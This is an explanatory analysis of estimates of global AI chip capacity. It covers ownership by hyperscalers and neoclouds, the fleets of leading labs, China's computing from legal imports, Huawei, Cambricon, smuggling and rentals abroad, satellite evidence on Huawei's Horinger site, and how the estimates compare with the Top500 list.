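CoreWeave, the largest "neocloud" (a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips), discloses enough for a separate estimate. Its fleet grew from 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW at the end of 2023 to 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later. The increase works out to 1,472 W per added chip, close to the 1,454 W of IT power that Epoch calculates for an H100 or H200. For 2025 CoreWeave gave only its power capacity, which reached 850 MW. Epoch divided the added capacity among chip types according to Nvidia's sales, and estimates that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100e at the end of the year,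 including chips awaiting installation. At typical rental prices, the chips it was running would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion in revenue that CoreWeave reported.

Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025 give this ranking:

| Owner | H100e | Approximate share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% |
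| Amazon | 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 12% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies together | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | About 3.3 million | 16% |

Google is clearly first, but the order of Amazon and Meta is uncertain because the gap between them is about 0.2 million and Meta's interval alone runs from 1.87 to 2.84 million. The ranking also omits chips that Microsoft and Meta designed themselves. Epoch AI says these two companies produce far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon do.

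The last row is what remains after subtracting the named owners. It agrees with Epoch's estimate that about a quarter of Nvidia's chips, or roughly 3.4 million H100e, belong to owners it can't break down. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the largest group is probably smaller neoclouds such as Nebius and Lambda, followed by businesses that buy their own chips and scientific laboratories. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025. Nvidia attributes about 15% of its AI sales that year to "sovereign AI", meaning projects supported by governments outside the United States. Companies own most of those projects, and many of these owners are neoclouds, so adding the two categories would count some chips twice.

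Epoch AI calculates that the five hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. An earlier edition, from April 2026, showed a rise from about 60% to about two-thirds. Both editions show an upward trend, but the revision to the latest figure is about half as large as the whole reported rise. The 71% is easy to confuse with the share of chips located in the United States, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put at 72% of the computing capacity delivered since 2022. The US figure includes American sites with other owners and excludes the hyperscalers' sites abroad.

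In late November 2026, the ownership data still ended with 2025. The five companies' capital spending rose to $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Epoch can no longer credit every TPU to Google because Anthropic is buying its own. Broadcom expected to deliver 1 GW of TPUs to Anthropic in 2026. At about 1,700 W of IT power per chip, that is roughly 600,000 TPUs, or 1.4 million H100e. Anthropic would own more computing capacity than Oracle did at the end of 2025.

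### OpenAI's power and its cloud bill

Ownership is a poor guide to which lab uses the chips, so Epoch AI estimates use separately. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines use as the capacity available to a lab, even if some of it is sometimes idle. Epoch AI (2026) started with five American labs because it knows that part of the industry best, and it does not mean to imply that the leading Chinese labs matter less.

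OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total power capacity over time. It reported 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers it 90% likely that this figure refers to IT power. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.95 GW, after allowing for rounding and possible errors in OpenAI's count.

The next step is to convert power into chips. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so Epoch assumes that each year's additions had the same mix as Nvidia's sales about a quarter earlier. An H100 needs about 1,450 W of IT power, which makes 690 H100e per megawatt. A GB200 system needs about 2,090 W for each of its GPUs, but each counts as 2.5 H100e, which makes about 1,210 per megawatt. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's whole fleet works out to about 892:

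1,950 MW × 892 H100e per MW ≈ 1.74 million H100e

The 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million. If OpenAI meant facility power, the total would be just over 1 million, which Epoch finds surprisingly low. A longer delay between sale and installation would also lower the estimate, because fewer of the efficient Blackwell chips would have been running by the end of the year.

Epoch also estimated the size of OpenAI's fleet from its reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because the fleet was growing so fast, the annual total has to be converted to a year-end rate, which would be about $24 billion a year if spending grew steadily. Epoch's median from this method is 1.64 million H100e (1.14 to 2.41 million), which implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. The two estimates differ by only 6% and use different kinds of evidence, which makes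 a large error less likely.

The two estimates differ more for the end of 2024. The power method gives 384,000 H100e and the spending method 506,000, or 32% more. If growth was steady, OpenAI was spending about $10 billion a year by then, which implies a price of about $2.30 per H100e-hour under the spending estimate and about $3 under the power estimate. One-year rentals of H100s cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 by late 2024. The power estimate could still be right if OpenAI was paying for older contracts, or if its spending rose mainly later in 2025 and was below $10 billion a year at the end of 2024. The two intervals overlap widely, and Epoch prefers the power estimate because it needs fewer assumptions.

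### Anthropic's capacity, as estimated by OpenAI

Anthropic hasn't published a comparable figure. Epoch AI relies on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about 75% of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch gives an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

Epoch assumes that Trainium2 chips used about 52% of this power. They provide 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 977 for the mix of Nvidia chips and TPUs that makes up the rest:

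0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 861 H100e per MW

Multiplying by 1.4 GW gives about 1.2 million H100e. Epoch's simulation gives a median of 1.19 million, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.72 million. Raising the assumed share of Trainium2 from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, so the result depends mostly on whether OpenAI's figure is right.

OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small to investors, so Anthropic's true capacity may have been higher. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending suggests it was lower. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. If that spending grew steadily, it reached an annual rate of about $10.8 billion by the end of December. At the $1.70 per H100e-hour that Epoch's spending estimate implies for OpenAI, that would pay for about 720,000 H100e. To have 1.19 million, Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.03 per H100e-hour.

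Part of that difference is plausible, because Trainium chips and TPUs cost less than Nvidia's for the same rated speed, and Anthropic's spending may have risen fastest near the end of the year. The two companies may also have counted power or spending differently. Satellite evidence makes 720,000 look too low. Anthropic probably had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi, and it also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. A figure around 1 million is well supported, but the memo is the main evidence for a higher figure.

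The growth rate is more doubtful than the level. Epoch had no power figure for the end of 2024, so it divided an estimated spending rate of $3.58 billion a year by $1.95 per H100e-hour and got about 209,000 H100e. Comparing that with 1.19 million gives 5.7-fold growth in a year, but the two estimates come from different methods. Using the spending-based figure of 720,000 for 2025 would give about 3.5-fold growth.

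Either way, the fleet is now much larger. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

### The labs inside larger companies

For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch starts with everything the parent company owns. It subtracts chips that probably weren't running yet, then estimates the lab's share of the rest. Epoch AI gives these medians and 90% intervals for the end of 2025, in millions of H100e:

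| Lab | Median | 90% interval | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Meaning of the power figure, mix of chips |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | DeepMind's share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Share used for advertising and recommendations |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | How much of Colossus 2 was running |

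Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine learning capacity serves its cloud business. Epoch assumes that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half, because Google also sells access to Gemini through its cloud, and that DeepMind uses 57% of the other half. Together that is 46% of the total:

4.98 million owned × 0.69 running × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The finance chief's statement is the only disclosure among the inputs for DeepMind's share, and it isn't clear whether "half" refers to power, money or computing speed. Epoch also looked at a line in Alphabet's accounts that mostly covers shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development, so DeepMind's research fleet was probably similar in size to OpenAI's. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone used about 40% of Google's capacity.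 Epoch points out that this is hard to reconcile with half going to the cloud business, since only about 10% would be left for Google's other internal uses, including running Gemini for consumers.

Meta has disclosed even less. Epoch estimates that 1.72 million of Meta's 2.31 million H100e were running and that the company's AI lab used about 52% of them, with a range of 33% to 81% that Epoch calls "vibe-sy". Epoch adds about 91,000 H100e that Meta may have rented. The evidence for the lab's share includes a SemiAnalysis model that assigns the lab about half of the capacity Meta added in 2025, and an offhand podcast remark that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs.

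SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because its parent company has published chip counts. Colossus 1 had 276,000 H100e, and the first cluster at Colossus 2 had 278,000. Epoch adds about 61,000 for smaller sites and rented chips, which gives the total of 615,000 in its launch announcement. Epoch now gives 635,000 on its method page and allows for a one-in-three chance that part of the second cluster there was already running.

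### Which chips count as a lab's own

When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in May 2026, the site's capacity moved from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the usage figures, but its owner stayed the same. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX then owned about 1.4 million H100e but had only about 1.1 million available for its own lab. Google, the largest chip owner, also agreed to rent about 280,000 H100e from SpaceX starting in October.

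There can also be a company between the chips' owner and their user. Microsoft was almost certainly the customer that brought in 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some neocloud capacity to its own customers. The chips Microsoft rents from CoreWeave still count as CoreWeave's, so Microsoft controls more computing capacity than the 3.5 million H100e in its own fleet.

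It is harder to decide whether to count the computing that a lab's cloud partners use to run its models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for this computing and counts all the revenue, so Epoch includes it in Anthropic's total, where it makes up roughly 10%. Before 2026, OpenAI received only 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud and didn't pay for the chips, so Epoch leaves those chips out. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%.

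Following each company's accounts is a reasonable way to measure what it pays for, but it makes OpenAI and Anthropic look closer in size than a single rule would. By Epoch's medians, OpenAI had 1.5 times Anthropic's capacity. The ratio rises to about 1.6 if partner-run models are left out for both labs, and to about 1.8 if they are included for both, using the high estimate for OpenAI.

Whether to count advertising and recommendation systems as AI use matters most for Meta. These systems choose which posts and ads people see, and the largest use the same transformer design as language models and train on thousands of GPUs. If Epoch counted them, Meta's total, including rented chips, would be about 1.8 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI's. Epoch leaves them out because it wants to measure work on frontier AI, but it acknowledges that the boundary isn't clear. For example, DeepMind's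 research may also improve Google's advertising.

### One company's share of the world's chips

Epoch gives an interval for Google's fleet, 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e, but gives Google's share of the world total only as a rounded 25%. If everyone else owns 15 million H100e, and that number is accurate to within about 15%, the world total has a 90% interval of roughly 17.9 to 22.3 million. Dividing Google's low end by the world's high end gives a share of 19%, and dividing Google's high end by the world's low end gives 33%.

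That range is too wide because Google's chips are part of the world total, so if Google has only 4.25 million, the total is smaller too. If everyone else has 15 million, Google's share runs from 4.25 ÷ 19.25 = 22% to 5.85 ÷ 20.85 = 28%. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval is about 21% to 29%.

The exaggeration is greater for companies that own mostly Nvidia chips, because Epoch calculates their fleets by multiplying an uncertain Nvidia total by an uncertain share. Meta's Nvidia fleet has a median of 1.84 million H100e and an interval from 1.42 to 2.37 million. If the Nvidia total of 13.6 million could be off by 17% either way, dividing Meta's low end by the total's high end, and Meta's high end by the total's low end, would put Meta's share of Nvidia's chips anywhere from 9% to 20%. Removing the error that both figures have in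 common narrows the range to about 11% to 17%.

A lab's share of the chips in use is calculated from the total running rather than the total sold. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e running, which is 9% of the 20 million sold, but that understates its share of the chips in use. Its share is 11% of Epoch AI's total of 16 million running chips, which assumes a one-quarter installation delay, or 15% of the 12 million that Epoch gives for a two-quarter delay. Most of the error in the OpenAI estimate doesn't cancel out in these shares, because Epoch derived OpenAI's capacity from power rather than from the number of chips sold.

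The five labs' combined 6.1 million H100e is 38% of the world's running capacity if that capacity is 16 million, but 51% if a two-quarter delay reduces it to 12 million. The 51% figure is too high, because the same delay would also mean that Google and Meta had fewer chips running. Using the low ends of Epoch's ranges for the share of their chips that were running, 55% for Google and 62% for Meta, reduces the five labs' total to about 5.7 million, or 47%. Epoch's claim that the five labs used less than half of the world's capacity therefore holds for either delay at its median estimates, but with the longer delay a modest error in the labs' capacity would be enough to overturn it.

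## Estimating how much computing China has

When Epoch AI launched its ranking of chip owners in April 2026, it estimated that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, or just over 1 million H100e. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate would be about 14% of Epoch AI's world total.

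The totals differ mainly because they cover different chips. Epoch's April figure covers chips that Chinese companies bought openly from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. ChinaTalk tries to count every chip that Chinese companies can use, including smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad.

### Reconciling the totals line by line

Epoch's separate estimates for each vendor make it possible to compare the two totals, in thousands of H100e:

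| Source of computing | Epoch, April 2026 | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought legally | 400 | 441 |
| AMD chips bought legally | 22 | 22 |
| Huawei's chips | 710 | 701 |
| Other Chinese designers' chips | Not counted | 204 |
| Smuggled chips | Not counted | 452 |
| Chips rented abroad | Not counted | 1,026 |
| Total | About 1,130 | About 2,850 |

The two estimates differ by only 3% in total for the categories they both include. ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei numbers from Epoch's data, so this agreement doesn't confirm either estimate. Rented chips account for 60% of the remaining gap, smuggled chips for 26%, and chips from smaller Chinese designers for 12%.

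Adding ChinaTalk's total to Epoch's figures for American cloud companies would count up to a million rented H100e twice.

ChinaTalk's interval is wider than its inputs justify, because ChinaTalk adds the low estimates for legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and rented chips to get the lower bound, and adds the high estimates to get the upper bound. If the errors in these estimates were independent, the interval would run from roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

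ChinaTalk commissioned a second estimate from Nick Corvino, who worked out how much computing China would need to train and run its models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million, and the two analysts compared results only after both had finished. The agreement is encouraging, but with errors this large it is probably partly luck.

In a comment below ChinaTalk's article, a reader cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second at the end of 2025. If those are 16-bit operations, the total equals the combined peak speed of about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk places inside China. The total equals only 0.8 million H100s if they are 8-bit operations.

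### Legal imports and older stock

Legal imports are the best-documented source of China's computing power, because the sellers are publicly traded companies that report their revenue. ChinaTalk estimates these imports at about 460,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with an interval from 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly all are Nvidia chips. After the United States restricted exports of the A100 and faster chips in October 2022, Nvidia designed weaker versions for China, and the US government later restricted those too.

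| Chip | Legal sales to China | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | Until October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Early 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The evidence is strongest for the H20. Epoch AI cites analysts who estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million of them in 2024 for over $12 billion, and Nvidia earned another $4.6 billion from the chip in spring 2025. Nvidia never reported separate revenue for the A800 and H800, so Epoch infers their numbers from China's share of Nvidia's data center sales, which was 19% at the time.

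An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e because its arithmetic is slow, but its memory is fast, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. The H800 counts as a full H100 even though Nvidia slowed its connections to other chips, which matter for training on large clusters.

A100s are the main part of the older stock, and ChinaTalk is less sure of its estimate for them than for later chips. Nvidia sold the same model worldwide, so its total sales don't show how many went to China. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese customers bought 10–20% of A100s before the restrictions. Epoch's Nvidia count starts in 2022, two years after the A100's release, which may explain why ChinaTalk's Nvidia total is 41,000 H100e higher.

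Both totals leave out even older Nvidia chips, and Epoch's Huawei estimates cover only 2024 and 2025. Neither total subtracts failed chips. These omissions probably matter little, since doubling the number of A100s would raise ChinaTalk's total by only 2%.

Legal imports could grow quickly if sales resume. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced it would allow exports of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. One H200 counts as almost seven H20s, so 460,000 H200s would double the legal total. But in May 2026, a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews reported that Nvidia hadn't delivered any. American regulators required buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

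### Huawei's chips and the width of an interval

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips. In 2025 it mainly sold the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C, which combines two processor dies and is more than twice as fast. Huawei doesn't publish how many it makes, so Epoch AI compares estimates from analysts, the press and the US government. The last column below gives each estimate in H100e, using the rates Epoch's figures imply, about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

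| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 554,000 |
| Epoch | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | No breakdown | No breakdown | 200,000 | 70,000–153,000 |

The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. That would explain much of the difference, because the 910C depended heavily on foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled such parts before the United States tightened its controls and obtained others through smuggling.

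Epoch gives a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e for 2025. Bernstein's estimate is well below that range, even though its chip count is only 12.5% lower than Epoch's, because it assumes far fewer 910Cs, which provide most of the computing power. Bloomberg's report of about 300,000 910Cs would give an even lower figure unless Huawei made many more 910Bs than Epoch thinks.

The interval therefore describes the likely error if SemiAnalysis is roughly right about the mix of chips. It doesn't account for the chance that Bernstein is right instead. Epoch prefers SemiAnalysis's estimate because it is much more detailed and SemiAnalysis knows the semiconductor industry better. That is a good reason to give the estimate more weight, but not to rule out Bernstein's. Even a one-in-ten chance that Bernstein's figures are right would lower the bottom of the interval to about 390,000.

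The conversion adds error that the interval doesn't include. Huawei hasn't published an 8-bit speed for the 910C, so Epoch assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed. If the chip ran no faster with 8-bit numbers, each 910C would count as 0.40 H100e and Huawei's 2025 total would fall to about 310,000.

Epoch counts all of Huawei's chips as Chinese-owned. This assumption seems safe. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company couldn't make enough chips even for China. Epoch also assumes that Huawei sold everything it made in 2025, which is less certain.

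For 2026, Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output from the supply of memory, the scarcest component:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and smuggled memory | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million agrees with a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's own expectations. Epoch estimates the computing power at only 880,000 H100e, because the new 950 chips have about half the rated speed of an H100. The number of chips produced would thus almost double, but their combined computing power would grow by only two-thirds. Epoch expects Nvidia to sell about 23 million H100e in the same year.

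### Cambricon's annual report

The Chinese chip designer Cambricon is much smaller than Huawei but discloses far more. According to its 2025 annual report, it sold 117,436 chips that year, including small processors for devices outside data centers. Epoch AI had to subtract those to find the number of Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip.

Epoch worked out from the 2024 accounts that the small processors sold for about 471 yuan each. In 2025, they brought in 3.39 million yuan:

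3,393,000 ÷ 471 ≈ 7,200 small processors

117,436 − 7,200 ≈ 110,200 Siyuan 590s

Even if the small processors cost half as much as assumed, which would mean Cambricon sold 14,400 of them, the estimate for the Siyuan 590 would fall by less than 7%. By contrast, the highest published estimate of Huawei's output in 2025 is four times the lowest.

Cambricon's computing power is less certain than its chip count because published speeds for its Siyuan 590 chip differ. Epoch uses an 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations per second, or 0.26 H100e per chip, which gives a total of about 29,000 H100e for 2025. A slide attributed to one of Cambricon's founders lists a 16-bit speed of 345 trillion. If the 8-bit speed is twice that, the total rises to about 38,000 H100e.

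ChinaTalk counts 170,000 Cambricon chips in all, while Epoch estimates about 135,000 for 2024 and 2025. Besides Huawei and Cambricon, ChinaTalk includes eight smaller designers, which together add about 160,000 H100e. Almost half of that comes from T-Head, which belongs to the online retailer Alibaba. Several of these smaller companies plan to go public, so their prospectuses could soon allow counts like the one for Cambricon.

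All of these conversions use the chips' rated speeds. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, so developers may get less computing from a Chinese H100e than from an Nvidia one.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists allegations that cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90% of that computing power comes from two cases:

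- US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100e, through a front company. The prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million worth reached China, but suggest that at least half of the total did.
- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e, if they went to China.

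Epoch then has to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Its median estimate is that 25% is detected, based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also discounts the allegations because some may be false or exaggerated. The resulting median is 530,000 H100e smuggled, equivalent to investigators finding about 130,000 at a 25% detection rate. The same 130,000 would imply 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10% and about 165,000 at 80%, the two ends of Epoch's range for that rate.

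Epoch's other method estimates sales inside China, where dealing in these chips is legal. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, using reports from journalists who contacted dealers. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for buyers who bypass the dealers, Epoch's median estimate for both years is 700,000 H100e.

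Each run of the simulation averages the two results, with more weight on the one based on diverted chips. The median is 660,000 H100e, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That interval is narrower than either method gives alone, which would make sense if their errors were unrelated. But both methods use some of the same cases, so the interval should probably be wider.

Two other estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. CNAS (2025) put their share of the training capacity that China acquired that year at 1% to 40%, with a median of 10%. ChinaTalk added its own simulation for 2025. Epoch AI compares the three in thousands of H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets:

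| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103 (13–599) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Taken from CNAS | 312 (176–565) | 452 (194–1,300) |
| Epoch | 159 (64–419) | 480 (189–1,289) | 663 (294–1,593) |

ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e, although CNAS assumed that about a third were slower A100s. Correcting this would lower ChinaTalk's total by roughly 37,000 H100e. Epoch's figure for 2025 is higher because it assumes more chips and a larger share of Blackwells. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS, so the overlap between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

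One new case can change the results considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro charges became public and 312,000 afterwards. Plans for new data centers also suggest large demand, but they don't show that the buyers obtained the chips. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* mentions Chinese companies' plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in western China.

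Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data on April 30, 2026, as a category separate from official Chinese customers. Together, the two categories come to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total. The share runs from 7% to 14% over the full range of Epoch's smuggling estimate. The 5% figure covers only official purchases.

### Chips rented abroad

Rented computing is the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's total. American export controls generally allow Chinese companies to use chips in other countries, so there are few court cases to learn from, and cloud companies rarely name their customers. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would say.

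ChinaTalk instead assigned ranges to known projects and ran a simulation. The most important project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Other projects in Southeast Asia serve Tencent and Alibaba, and tender documents provide some evidence about sites in America and Europe. ChinaTalk then scaled the result up to allow for undiscovered rentals. Its median estimate is about 1.03 million H100e, with an interval from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

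ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between China and the data centers. This argument is unconvincing, since the chips that must exchange data quickly during training are all at the same site. Another reader suggests in a comment on the article that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

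The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, also puts remote access at about 1 million H100e in 2026, and expects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the institute estimates China's total computing at 4.6 million H100e, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. Subtracting the rented chips leaves 3.6 million inside China, twice ChinaTalk's figure. The institute's estimate is more recent, but Huawei's expected output for 2026 would explain only about half of the difference. The rest would have to come from other suppliers, more smuggling or different assumptions about the existing stock.

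### Hidden names, missing supercomputers and visible models

Lists of individual clusters can't settle these questions. Epoch's GPU Clusters dataset covers only 10–20% of the capacity that existed in early 2025, and it replaces the names of Chinese clusters with neutral labels and rounds their figures, probably to protect its sources. Much of the information comes from what Chinese owners publish, and they might remove it if it drew attention in the United States, especially if they use restricted chips. The figures are probably rounded because an exact chip count could identify a cluster almost as easily as its name.

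This makes the Chinese entries much harder to check, because outside users can't look for the original announcement, compare the site with satellite images or tell whether two entries describe parts of the same campus. Rounding also adds error. If Epoch rounds to one significant figure, an entry of 20,000 chips could stand for anything from 15,000 to 25,000. The rounding errors should partly cancel out in a national total, but they could easily change the order of two clusters or create a false jump in size between years.

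The Top500 list of scientific supercomputers has a different gap, because owners choose whether to submit results. Chinese operators largely stopped submitting their fastest new machines in the early 2020s, so China's share of the list fell even though the machines still existed. A Chinese system called LineShine now tops the November 2026 list, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Neither the earlier fall nor the return to first place is a good measure of China's AI capacity, because the list ranks machines by high-precision scientific arithmetic and a single submission can change who is first.

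Chinese AI models are easier to track than the clusters that trained them, because their developers often disclose more than the leading American labs do. Epoch's list of Chinese models probably still has gaps, but even a complete list would be little help in estimating national computing capacity. Kimi K2's pretraining, for example, took roughly 3.0 × 10^24 operations, which 10,000 H100s could perform in about nine days at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision.

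Developers can reveal more by describing their hardware. The food delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If those were Ascend 910Cs, the cluster would have about 38,000 H100e. That would make it one of the larger known Chinese clusters, but it would hold only about 2% of the computing that ChinaTalk estimates is in the country.

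### Huawei's data center at Horinger

In AI Data Centers, Epoch does name Chinese sites, and it can measure them from satellite images without relying on owners' announcements. On November 6, 2026, Epoch published a report on Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. It estimated that the site had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center at the time.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives this timeline, with running totals for the whole site:

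| Date | Building that starts running | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 2 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 6 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

Epoch's evidence that a building is running is better here than at many American sites. In March 2026, satellite images showed water vapor above Building 1's cooling towers but none above Building 4's. Epoch didn't count Building 4 until May, when cars were parked outside and its fans were spinning, which shows up in satellite images as colored smears.

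The cooling equipment on the first four buildings could support 286 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch checked this figure against the capacities of the electrical substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). It then multiplied the 286 MW by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the surrounding development zone, to get about 217 MW. Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than the zone's average. If they were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000, or 9% of Colossus 2's capacity at the time of the report.

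Xataka reports that Epoch's estimate corresponds to about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Epoch inferred this mix from its estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay before installation. The estimate therefore can't be used to check whether SemiAnalysis or Bernstein is right about Huawei's output, because it already depends on an assumption about that output.

Horinger also shows why electrical power is a poor basis for comparing Chinese and American sites. At the end of November, Horinger had 14% of the IT power of Colossus 2 but only 5.5% of its computing power, because Colossus 2's Nvidia chips perform about 2.5 times as many operations per watt. An analyst who applied the American ratio of computing power to electrical power to Horinger's 170 MW would estimate about 200,000 H100e.

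## Checking a figure against other trackers

Epoch's estimate for Horinger depends on its own assumptions about Huawei's sales, so a second estimate would be useful. But comparing two trackers tests a figure only if they calculated it independently, and few did. Some alternatives to Epoch measure a different kind of computing, several reuse Epoch's data, and Epoch borrows estimates from commercial research firms.

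### The Top500 measures, but few AI clusters take part

The Top500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993. Owners run the High Performance Linpack benchmark, which uses 64-bit arithmetic, and submit the result for the June or November edition. The list therefore gives a measured speed rather than a data sheet's peak, and usually the power drawn during the test, so it is a good check on estimates for the machines it includes. For example, the formula in Epoch's GPU Clusters dataset gives 69 MW for the American supercomputer El Capitan, while TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists 29.7 MW.

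Most company clusters are absent from the Top500 list because nobody submitted them. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) describes the list as the machines "that happened to submit benchmark results". Microsoft's Eagle is the only hyperscaler machine in the top ten. Nine of the ten have a power figure, and these total 205 MW, about a sixth of the 1,246 MW that Epoch AI gives for Colossus 2.

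The ranking of supercomputers also depends on the number format. China's LineShine, in first place, is about 20% faster than El Capitan in 64-bit arithmetic. On a second benchmark that allows shorter numbers, which are closer to what AI models use, El Capitan is about twice as fast. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes LineShine's smaller gain from shorter numbers to its use of ordinary processors without accelerators.

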